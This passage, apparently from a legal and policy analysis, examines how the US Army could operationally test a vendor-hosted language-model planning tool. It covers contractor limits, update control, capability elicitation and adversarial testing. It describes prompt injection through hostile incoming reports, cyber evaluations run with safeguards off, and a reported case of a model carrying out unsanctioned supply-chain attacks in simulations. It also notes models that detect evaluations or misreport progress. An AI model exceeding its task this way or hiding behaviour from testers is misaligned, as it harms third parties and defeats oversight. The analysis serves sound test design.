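Excluding the vendor's engineers may not be possible, because the Army cannot expect the service to keep running for two weeks without them. If the vendor agreed, the Army could load a copy of the model onto its own machines for the exercise, but it would then be testing a system with different hardware and a different repair crew. If the model stopped responding, it might stay down until the exercise ended, although in war one of the vendor's engineers would restart it.

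The argument is weakest on whether anyone "plans" for this support, because a vendor's hosting of a model every day in peacetime does not prove that the Secretary plans for the vendor to host it in a war. In an AI strategy that the Secretary signed on January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. This solves only part of the problem, because the language stops a vendor from forbidding a lawful use in combat but does not oblige the vendor to keep an engineer on call.

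### More help than the division would get in war

The exception covers the vendor's staff only "to the extent" of their planned role, and the vendor can exceed that role without sending anyone to the exercise.

Suppose the contract provides two on-call engineers for all the Army's users. If six engineers watch the test division's requests, at least four of them have no planned role, even if they work remotely. Remote staff are also easy to miss. Even on the San Juan, a submarine with very few entrances, GAO could not establish whether IBM's staff had left before testing resumed. For a remote service, the testers would need the vendor's duty roster and a log of every employee who viewed the division's requests, changed a setting or restarted a machine.

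The vendor might use only the planned engineers but have them answer the test division's calls first. The division could use an ordinary account and the ordinary help line, so that the engineers do not know which calls come from the test. They may still guess if the vendor has few military customers, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

A vendor can also help by reserving machines for the test, because a hosted model slows down when many customers use it at once. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a service that can handle 100 requests a minute takes an average of 1.2 seconds to answer when 50 arrive each minute, 12 seconds when 95 arrive, and a minute when 99 arrive. A division that tests the tool on a lightly used network could therefore get answers many times faster than it would in a war, when every headquarters is using the same service.

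Reserving the machines might not break the contractor bar, because an employee who assigned them a month earlier was arguably not involved in conducting the test. But the Department of Defense's software testing manual, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), addresses the problem in another way, by requiring test strategies to include load tests. These check whether the system can support all its users with the computing power and network bandwidth provided. The testers could generate artificial requests to stand in for the other headquarters, and give the division only the share of capacity that the contract guarantees in war.

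Network links matter even more, because an enemy will try to cut them. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, a division that loses its link also loses the model and the vendor's engineers. If the model runs on isolated machines, it can keep working, but a remote engineer cannot repair it. Adding a line into those machines just for the exercise would give the vendor's staff a role they could not have in combat. The department requires an initial operational test to include the interference and attacks the system is likely to face, so the testers should cut the link for part of the exercise and record how the division's staff manage without it.

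### How repair time changes the result

Extra help can change a test result considerably. Suppose the planning tool fails, on average, once in every 20 hours of operation. With the vendor's engineers on site, each repair takes half an hour. With the support the Army plans to have in war, each repair takes six hours, most of which the staff spend waiting for someone with the right access.

Availability is the share of the time that the tool is working. To calculate it, the testers divide the average operating time between failures by that time plus the average repair time:

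- With the vendor's engineers on site: 20 ÷ (20 + 0.5) = 97.6 percent.
- With the support planned for war: 20 ÷ (20 + 6) = 76.9 percent.

If the exercise runs day and night for two weeks, or 336 hours, the tool is down for about 8 hours with the engineers on site and almost 78 hours with the planned support. It would fail about 16 times with the engineers on site and only 13 times with the planned support, because it cannot fail while it is already down. The testers should count failures per hour of operation, because the number per week is misleading.

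Suppose the Army requires 90 percent availability. The tool would pass comfortably in the test with engineers on site, but would fall well short when the division took it to war. To meet the requirement there, the Army would have to cut the average repair time to about 2 hours and 13 minutes, or get the vendor to make the tool run for 54 hours between failures. The Army could pay for either improvement, but because the tool had passed the test, it would not know that it needed one.

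Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. With only thirteen failures, the true average time between failures might be anywhere from 15 to 25 hours. Across that range, availability would be between 71 and 81 percent with the planned support and about 97 or 98 percent with the engineers on site.

If the testers keep the extra engineers during the test and later replace each half-hour repair with six hours in the calculation, they will correct the repair time but not the failure rate. Engineers watching the servers may notice one running out of memory and restart it during a quiet moment, so a failure that would have happened in war never appears in the records. The tool would also be available for nearly the whole exercise, so the testers would not see how the staff plan supply routes without it for six hours.

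Even the six-hour figure holds only if the engineers can reach the system. If jamming cuts their link during one failure in four and they have to wait 12 hours to start work, those repairs take 18 hours instead of six. The average repair time then rises to nine hours, and availability falls to 69 percent.

### When a changed model is still "the system being tested"

Congress did not specify in section 4171(d) how much a system may change and still be "the system being tested". Subsection (b) suggests a narrow answer for the final report, because it requires the Director to say whether "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The Director's opinion therefore covers the version that the troops used and is hard to extend to a model that the vendor released a month later.

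A vendor can find some support for a broader answer in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that contains the policy limit on contractors. The department requires an initial operational test to use software that represents what troops will receive. It defines that software by what the developer has built so far and by the "product roadmap", the plan for later versions. The vendor could argue that the system is a regularly improved service, so releasing a new version in the second week is part of its normal operation. That is reasonable if the testers want to know whether updates arrive on time and without interrupting the staff's work. But a roadmap describes only what the vendor intends, so the testers cannot use it to show that the next model will avoid the destroyed bridge.

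A more practical approach is to ask whether a change could alter the results the testers are measuring. Restarting the same version on the same kind of machine should not, and a patch to the login page probably won't. New weights could change every answer. A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, could also easily alter the results. Adding a sentence that tells the model to prefer short routes, for example, might lead it to send convoys over bridges it would otherwise have avoided. A tighter safety filter might block requests that mention explosives, which would seriously hinder planning for ammunition deliveries.

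A change of hardware can also matter if the vendor compresses the model to fit a smaller machine. *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on AI systems, tells testers to consider the effects of compression. The manual does not apply to generative AI, but this advice is just as useful for a language model.

The testers can check a doubtful change by replaying recorded requests before and after it, a form of regression testing. Since a language model may answer the same request differently each time, they should compare error rates rather than wording. Suppose 10 of 500 routes used a closed bridge before an update and 20 of 500 did afterward. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. With 2,000 requests, and 40 errors before the update and 80 after, the gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance.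 A replay can help the testers decide whether they need another field test, but it cannot replace one.

### Frozen versions, announced updates and continuous updating

If the vendor freezes the model, the system prompt and the filters for the whole exercise, the testers can say clearly how well that version performed with those settings and that support.

The claim holds only while the Army uses that version. If the vendor updated the model every week in normal use, freezing it only for the exercise would be misleading, because the troops would never receive the version that passed. The Army could instead keep the tested version in the field until it has tested the next one. Soldiers would then be using an older model, and the vendor would have to keep supporting it and fixing its security flaws.

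With announced updates, the vendor tells the testers in advance what will change and when. The testers can then pause the exercise, replay their recorded requests, and keep separate results for each version. But the results for each version will be less precise. If a division succeeds in 48 of 60 missions with one version, its success rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If an update arrives halfway through and the rate stays the same, the margin for each version is about 14 points. The testers also learn how well the headquarters copes with a planned change, which may be worth knowing if it will face one every month.

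The test plan should include any announced update. If the plan specifies a single version, replacing that version during the exercise departs from the plan and needs the usual approvals. An update can also affect data that the testers collected before the exercise, and the instruction requires them to review any data they have already accepted that later hardware or software changes may have affected.

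With continuous updating, the vendor can change the model at any time and may not tell anyone. The testers can then claim only that the service performed at a certain level during those two weeks. That result is some evidence that the vendor can keep a changing service working, and the test may be realistic if troops will use the same changing service in war. But the result is a weak basis for predicting next month's performance. The testers also may not be able to investigate the bridge error, because the version that made it may no longer be running.

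Continuous updating also lets the vendor's engineers correct the system while the testers are grading it. On the fifth day of the exercise, an engineer who has read about the bridge error could add a line about destroyed bridges to the system prompt. The engineer could call this maintenance or support, which the exception covers. But if the vendor would need three weeks to make the same fix in war, making it overnight during the test goes beyond the planned role. The contractor for Joint STARS had software engineers at the airfield working full time on fixes, and a model's vendor could do the same from its own offices. Whether or not the fix was allowed, the testers should count the original error and treat the results after the fix as those of a new version.

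Sometimes the best fix is to restore an earlier version of the software, called a rollback. The Department of Defense's software manual requires testers to confirm that rollback procedures exist and work. If the bridge error first appeared after an update that morning, a rollback might fix it. When the model runs in the vendor's cloud, soldiers can roll it back only if the contract gives them the controls. The testers could order a rollback during the exercise and time it.

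After the initial test, the Pentagon relies on follow-on operational tests to evaluate changes to a system. The instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI systems but does not explain what this means. Program managers must set criteria for reevaluating a system, such as the passage of time or a major change in the operating environment. As written, the software manual is stricter, requiring test strategies to include testing with realistic missions for every software release.

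A full field exercise after every update would be impractical for a model that changes monthly. For the planning tool, the Army could require a short field test whenever the vendor replaces the weights. After a change to the system prompt or a filter, it could replay recorded requests and hold a field test only if the error rate had changed. The policy limit would apply to these later tests, but the contractor bar would not.

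### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's leaders want to field new models much faster than operational testers are used to working. In its January strategy, the Department of War told its chief digital and AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft needed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its isolated cloud for top secret work.

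The 30-day goal leaves little time to use a test result. Suppose a vendor releases a new model every 90 days. The Army starts using one on day 30, tests it in a two-week exercise that ends on day 44, and receives the testers' report 60 days later, on day 104. The next model comes out on day 90 and is due in the field by day 120. The Army would have only 16 days to use the report before the model it describes was due to be replaced.

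There are good reasons to update a model quickly, since an old one may make mistakes that a new one avoids, and an enemy may be using something better. The strategy also asks program managers to buy AI systems in modular form, so that another company can replace a part without the prime contractor's help. This could reduce the division's dependence on one vendor's engineers, but it would also make it easy to replace the model that the Army had tested.

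The department lists testing among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. It set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly to deal with blockers and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could apparently waive a follow-on test that only Pentagon policy requires, or the policy limit on the vendor's staff. It cannot waive the contractor bar or the initial operational test in section 4171.

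A waiver would not make an old result apply to a new model. If the Army fields an update without testing it, it can say that the earlier version passed and that replaying requests revealed no new problems, but it should not describe the new version as operationally tested.

### Who controls a deployed model

A 2026 dispute between the department and Anthropic produced unusually detailed evidence about how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the department insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. The department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) identified in an appeal brief.

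The department warned in a court filing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior before or during a war if the company felt that the military was crossing its "red lines", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. At a hearing, a government lawyer raised the possibility that Anthropic would manipulate future updates. But the government conceded that it had no evidence that the company could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government added that an audit was under way.

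Anthropic replied that it had no such power. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in an April filing that it had no visibility into its models after the Pentagon deployed them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". It also pointed out that the Pentagon could test a model before deploying it.

The courts reached different results on the two designations. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of them, finding that the company's limits on use were "purely contractual" and that it had no technical way to enforce them. By then the department had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and argued instead that it could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the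 court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options.

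If, as is undisputed, Anthropic's engineers cannot reach a deployed copy of Claude, they can neither switch it off during a battle nor repair it. The combat-role exception would then let them do very little during a test. It would matter mainly for the staff of the cloud company and the integrator, who can reach the machines.

A developer without access to the current version still decides what goes into the next one, so the department's concern about updates applies even without a backdoor. Testing each update before installing it would probably catch an obvious change, such as a new refusal to plan ammunition convoys, but might miss one that appears only in rare conditions. Keeping a tested version in service reduces this risk, and the government could do so without the vendor's cooperation if it held the weights.

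The customer can also force a change of model. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. A planning tool that relied on Claude would have needed a different model by early September, and an operational test from the previous winter would no longer have described the tool the division was using.

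## Eliciting what a model can do

A vendor that hosts a model for the Army in peacetime may keep hosting it in wartime, so the combat-role exception can cover at least some of its staff. The exception fits elicitation much less well, because an engineer who spends the exercise searching for prompts that bring out a model's best answers or worst behavior does a job that exists only because of the test.

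### Work that nobody does in combat

Suppose the developer of the planning tool's model offers to send six researchers to the exercise. They would rewrite the model's instructions, connect it to better mapping software, and run every request twenty times, keeping the best route. Then they would switch off the safety filter and try to get the model to do something dangerous. The testers would learn a lot from this, but the Army doesn't plan to have anyone do these things in war, so the exception does not obviously cover their work.

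The developer could argue that anything that helps a division get more out of the model is "support", one of the jobs the exception lists. That might be right for part of the work. If the Secretary plans to put one of the developer's engineers in each wartime headquarters to improve the staff's prompts, one engineer can do that in the test too. The argument doesn't work for removing safeguards, because nobody on the American side will do that in battle. The enemy might try it, but the exception covers only work that the Secretary plans for the developer's employees to do.

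The Pentagon's own limit on contractors has a wider exception, but it helps little with elicitation, which isn't part of a division's everyday work either. Both rules apply only to operational testing, so how much they restrict elicitation depends largely on how much of it has to happen during that testing.

### What the vendor can do that outsiders often cannot

A skilled outsider with an ordinary account can vary the prompts, add tools and give the model more time. Other methods usually need the developer's cooperation.

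One way to find out what a model can do is to test a version without safeguards. When a model refuses to plan an attack on a computer network, an ordinary customer can't tell whether it could have planned one. The developer can turn off the filters that check requests and answers, and may also have a version not trained to refuse.

Another way to elicit what a model can do is to train it further on the task. The buyer of a hosted service can do this only as far as the vendor allows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which counts extra training as elicitation, along with better prompts, more tools and teams of cooperating models. Under that framework, the effort put into elicitation should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model.

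The developer can also read the model's full reasoning. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a vendor may show its customers only a summary. The full version might show whether the planning tool missed the note about the destroyed bridge or read it and sent the trucks anyway. It can also expose cheating, which a tester who sees only the final results could mistake for skill. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

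Finally, the developer knows how it trained the model. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI calls for independent test cases that have nothing in common with the training data and that testers do not share with the developer. The manual does not cover generative AI, and this rule would be hard to apply to a large language model. One reason is that only the developer can search the training data for the test cases, but it can't search for cases it isn't allowed to see. Testers can get around this by writing new cases after training ends, though they would have to do so again for the next model.

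Most of this help does not require the developer's employees to attend the test. The contractor bar restricts who can take part in the test, not the testers' access to the model. If the developer delivers a version without filters in March for an operational test in May, its staff have not taken part in that test.

### How much the results change

The easiest kind of elicitation to measure is letting a model work for longer. Testers measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, dated from May 2025 to March 2026, much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Each model attempted every task ten times, five without feedback and five with a message after each answer showing whether it was right or how well it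 scored.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Increase | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 points |
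| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already allow large budgets for those tasks. The experiment therefore increased those budgets relatively little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the exception, since 625 times the budget made almost no difference. The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems.

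AISI thinks extra work helps most when a model can check its own answers, for example by running the code it has written. A planning tool might therefore improve a good deal with a larger budget if it can check its routes against an up-to-date map, but otherwise it might only produce longer explanations for the same bad route.

In the same experiment, letting a model answer the expert questions repeatedly raised its score by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when it was told after each try whether it was right. Such feedback is useful for finding out what a model can do. But nobody in a division headquarters can tell the tool that its route is wrong and let it keep guessing, since the staff may not know about the error until a truck reaches the bridge.

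AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80 percent chance of success. For the best models it had tested by spring 2026, this was roughly 2 hours on a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours on 50 million. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it. AISI and the security company Irregular had already warned about small token budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

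Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and controls when it is called again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds across five models on the same tasks, and argues that published scores don't separate what a model can do from what its scaffold lets it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that differences in elicitation changed results on certain tasks much more than a change of model version did.

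That 2024 comparison may no longer hold, because some new models have performed much better than their predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its tests of complete cyberattacks rose from 27 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Either way, a score from a hurried test with a poor scaffold may badly understate what the model can do.

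### The December 2026 tests

The UK institute's latest cyber tests show what outside testers can do when a developer gives them unusual access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike in earlier tests of this kind, the institute did not deliberately leave a way in, and experts reviewed the network's security before the attacks.

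Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts it finished, at about $429, and an unrelated computer fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results also don't show how much the safeguards help, since that would require running the same attacks with the safeguards on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, so a soldier with an ordinary account would be using a rather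 different product from the one AISI tested.

The setup differed from a real attack in other ways. AISI mistakenly gave the models more initial access to the network than it had intended, though no passwords. Nobody was defending the network, so the tests did not measure whether the models could have avoided detection. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, and was smaller than most company networks. AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than they could show on this one network.

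The successes are much more informative than the failures. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which is good evidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. Even one success would have proved that it could break in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not prove that it can't, and AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

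### How typical users fare

Whether the Army needs this sort of help to test its planning tool depends on whether it wants to know how typical users fare with the tool, the most the model could do, or how the model behaves under attack. Testers can easily confuse these questions, because the same researchers may offer to help with all of them.

The Army doesn't need the vendor to elicit a model's capabilities to learn how typical users fare with it. Congress wrote "typical military users" into the definition of operational testing, and in this case those users are staff officers with the training and instructions they would have in a war. A company researcher who gave them better prompts would spoil the result, much as a company mechanic would by repairing their trucks during a vehicle test.

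The staff need proper training before the exercise, because otherwise the vendor might object that poor teaching could be to blame for any poor results. The Pentagon raised a similar objection about the Aquila's operators in the 1980s, and it was partly right. The vendor can help write the course, as long as the people writing it don't know the test scenario and the Army will give the same course to every division.

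A better objection is that people improve with practice. Officers who have used a language model for a year pick up tricks that nobody taught them, and pass them on, so a two-week test with newly trained staff may understate how well they would do later. The Army could address this by also testing a headquarters that has already used the tool for several months. It still wouldn't need the vendor's researchers, because the officers would have learned the tricks themselves.

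Some elicitation is part of the product, though. The vendor decides how the tool phrases each request to the model and how many tokens the model may spend on it. Those choices belong in the test if the troops will get them too. If the Army's contract pays for 64,000 tokens per request and the vendor quietly allows 5 million during the exercise, the staff will be testing a tool the Army hasn't bought. The testers should write the token budget into the test plan and check the logs to confirm that the tool stayed within it.

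### The most the model could do

The Army might want to know the limits of the model's abilities before it decides what the tool may access. If the model can break into a well-defended network, the Army may not want to give it an account on the division's servers, even if no officer ever asks it to attack anything.

Developmental testing is the natural place to find out what a model can do. The vendor's engineers may lawfully take part, and they can spend weeks on extra training or better scaffolds without keeping a division of troops waiting. What a model can do also doesn't depend on having typical users. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's definition of its top level of cyber risk by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The Zero Energy tests are directly relevant to that ability, although they had no users or defenders and would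 have made a very poor operational test.

There is also a legal reason to do this work separately. The troops will not use a model with its safeguards removed. Since the Director reports only on the version that the troops tested, an operational test of that model would produce an opinion about the wrong version.

An officer who relies on an AI tool wants to know how often it gets a request right, while someone worried about the worst case wants to know whether it can do a task at all. To assess the worst case, testers often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several attempts. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks in one of Irregular's test suites. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that such figures leave out how a model reached its answer. Two models with similar scores may behave differently, for instance if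 one is more likely to misreport its progress.

One objection to leaving the matter to developmental testing is that a model's abilities depend on where it is running. The planning tool might be harmless on a laboratory computer and dangerous on a division's network, where it can read real orders and send messages. That is a good reason to copy the division's tools and permissions into the laboratory, but not to bring the vendor's researchers to the field. The U.S. Code also lets the Director add information about a system's operational capabilities to the report, "based on the testing conducted", so the report can still include anything surprising that the model does during the exercise.

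A more serious problem is that findings about what a model can do go out of date. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 with the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, which no earlier model had done.

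A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In its early guidance on when to test again, AISI listed new tools and elicitation methods as well as model updates. A better scaffold published in June may make a model tested in May look much more capable. The Army would therefore have to repeat this work, perhaps for every new version. That is a burden, but a smaller one in a laboratory than in a field exercise. The Zero Energy attacks had a median cost of $168, so repeating one is cheap once someone has built the network, although building it took five months.

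The vendor may also have reasons not to try very hard, because it wants the tool to look good at planning routes and harmless at everything else. Moving the work to developmental testing, where the law allows the vendor to take part despite this bias, would not remove it. But the Army can have its own people direct the experiments, as AISI did with OpenAI's models, and record how much effort went into each one.

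No amount of testing can find the true maximum of what a model can do. Testers can at best show that its score has stopped rising as they add more tokens, better tools and more training. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they have only a lower limit on the model's ability. Developmental testing can estimate the maximum about as well as anyone can, but the estimate may not be very good.

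### How the model behaves under attack

An enemy can manipulate the planning tool without breaking into it. Suppose the tool reads incoming reports, and the enemy sends one containing a hidden instruction to treat a northern road as the only safe route. If the model follows the instruction, the convoys may drive into an ambush. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both its orders and its information as text.

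This belongs in an operational test because Congress required "realistic combat conditions" and combat includes an enemy. Department of Defense policy supports this. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity testing during an operational test to include representative users and a representative environment, and allows it to include cyber threats. Users matter because a staff officer who knows the area might refuse to send anyone down the northern route, even if the attack succeeds against the model.

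The contractor bar would often exclude the people who know best how to mislead a model, because they are often the people who trained it. They know which tricks worked on earlier versions and which the latest training did not fully fix. But choosing and launching attacks during the exercise would count as taking part in the test, and the bar rules that out because they have no similar planned role in combat. If the testers go ahead without them and nothing bad happens, the reason may only be that the attackers weren't very good.

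The vendor's researchers could greatly reduce the conflict by looking for weaknesses during developmental testing and giving the testers a list of attacks to use in the field. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the department issued a manual on developmental cyber testing that applies to all of its systems. Earlier testing would not remove the conflict, though, because a vendor that finds a weakness will normally fix it, and should. By the time of the exercise, the attacks on the vendor's list may be the ones least likely to work. The testers also can't ask the vendor for new attacks when the model changes or the staff react in an unexpected way.

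Testing without the vendor's help is probably more realistic when the enemy is weak, because that enemy won't have the vendor's help either, and a government team with an ordinary account may be a fair stand-in. But a powerful state could spend a year studying the model, steal the weights or hire someone who used to work for the developer. The vendor's knowledge would partly make up for the testers having only two weeks, so leaving it out could make the enemy in the exercise much weaker than the real one.

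The rule also treats attackers and defenders differently. If the vendor's security staff will watch for attacks on the service in wartime, the exception lets them do so in the test, with no more effort than they would make in wartime, but it doesn't let their colleagues help the attackers. A test could therefore pit expert defenders against amateur attackers, which would make the tool look safer than it is.

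A model may also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI told the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, then watched for unauthorized attacks. The model's attacks included planting malicious code in software projects that other people would use. Another AI system simulated the whole scenario, so no real project was harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks in 29.2 percent of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

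AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such behavior, because it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. The Army would want to know this too, since it shows how much depends on the filters. But it should find out in developmental testing, and leave the filters on for the exercise if the troops will have them in a war.

### What 400 clean trials prove

Suppose a government team attacks the planning tool 400 times, with different messages and requests, and the tool never does anything harmful. That sounds reassuring. If the true chance of a harmful act in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in 400 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 400 times. This comes to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.75 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.75 percent, but they can't say that it is zero. (Dividing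 three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.)

A rate of 0.75 percent would mean one harmful act in about 134 attacks. An enemy who could try 100 times would have a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the team would need about 3,000 trials with no harmful acts, far more than it could fit into most field exercises.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team wrote only 20 different messages and sent each one 20 times, the results for any one message would probably be similar. In the worst case, the 400 trials would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 14 percent.

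The limit also holds only for conditions like those the team tested. Suppose all 400 messages were in English, but in the war 5 percent of the enemy's attacks arrive as text hidden in map images. If half of those cause the tool to do harm, the harm rate across all attacks will be at least 2.5 percent, more than three times the reported limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing of AI warns about this kind of inference, because a small change in the input can alter a model's output, and frequent changes to the system make it even harder to generalize from one test. Some models also show signs of detecting evaluations, so they may behave differently in a war.

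The percentage means even less against an intelligent enemy. Accidents happen more or less at random, but an attacker who finds one message that works will send it repeatedly. The commander most needs to know whether such a message exists, and 400 trials without a failure are weak evidence that none does unless the people who wrote the test messages were skilled at attacking the tool. The report should therefore state who devised the attacks, how long they had and what access the vendor gave them. If the vendor's researchers had spent a month looking for weaknesses and the government team had built on what they found, the limit would still be 0.75 percent, but the commander would have much better reason to trust the tool.

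## Who may set the criteria and judge the results

Even if a vendor's engineers stay away from the Army's exercise, the vendor can influence the result by helping decide what counts as a good route. Subsection (e) of section 4171 limits whom the Director may hire for advice on a test and which companies may help set its criteria.

### Advisers and criteria

Under subsection (e)(1) in the U.S. Code, the Director may not hire any person (which can be a company) for "advisory and assistance services" on the testing of a system if that person has taken part in developing, producing or testing it for a military department, a defense agency or another Pentagon contractor. Under (e)(2), the Director may waive this limit in writing if sufficient steps have been taken to keep the adviser impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General must review each waiver.

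Under (e)(3), a contractor that has done any of the same kinds of work may not be involved "(in any way)" in establishing criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation. For the planning tool, a criterion for data collection might require the testers to log every route, including those the staff reject. A criterion for performance assessment might count a route as a failure if it arrives after the convoy should have left. A criterion for evaluation might require the division to deliver 85 percent of its fuel on time. The model's developer may not help write any of these. The Director can't waive this limit or the contractor bar in (d).

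The limit in (e)(3) applies to a contractor that has worked on "a system". Read literally, it would stop every company that has ever built a weapon from helping to set the criteria for any operational test. Congress probably meant the system that the criteria are for.

The limit on criteria may apply much more broadly than the contractor bar, which covers only the initial operational test of certain major programs. Congress limited the bar in subsection (d) to the test "required under subsection (a)" and left those words out of (e)(3). Section 4171 also addresses smaller programs, whose test articles are covered in subsection (c). The broader reading fits the words better, although "the operational test and evaluation" in (e)(3) could be read to mean the test that subsection (a) requires. On the broader reading, the limit applies to the planning tool and to any follow-on test after an update.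 The developer's engineers might then be free to restart the model during the exercise, as far as department policy allows, but not to help decide how heavily an outage counts against it.

The contractor bar applies to a company's employees, while (e)(3) applies to the company itself, so a vendor could violate (e)(3) by emailing a scoring rule. But (e)(3) covers only setting criteria, not applying them. In an initial operational test, the contractor bar covers most of that work, because evaluating the results is part of the test.

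### The Director's own contractors

In June 1989, five months before Congress enacted these limits, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Director's use of contractors. The subcommittee found that some companies had monitored and assessed operational tests of weapons they had helped to develop. A GAO review published in December 1990 found that about 90 percent of the Director's office's $34.8 million budget for fiscal years 1987 to 1989 went to contractors. Private companies received $18.5 million of this, and $12.5 million went to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that the government funds but does not run.

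The Director stopped using private companies in March 1990 and relied on the Institute alone. GAO thought this appropriate because the Institute had no commercial interest in weapons and did not work for private companies or the military services. But GAO still found possible conflicts of interest.

Three of the Institute's 51 consultants had worked on defense programs and later assessed operational testing of the same programs. Two had helped oversee military space programs as officials. The third had studied the Army's planned light helicopter for a private company. That company later prepared a proposal for a contractor that won a development contract. The Institute knew about all three but did not tell the Director, because it was satisfied there was no conflict of interest. GAO had no evidence that their earlier work had affected their advice.

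The Institute's work for other Pentagon offices also raised questions. It compared aircraft that might meet the Army's needs, including modified Apaches, tiltrotors and light helicopters, for the Under Secretary for Acquisition. It was then due to help the Director assess the testing of whichever light helicopter the Army chose. Different staff did the two jobs, but an institute that has recommended an aircraft may be reluctant to find fault with it later. GAO found two similar cases, and a fourth in which the same staff did much the same work on both the developmental and operational tests of an air defense weapon.

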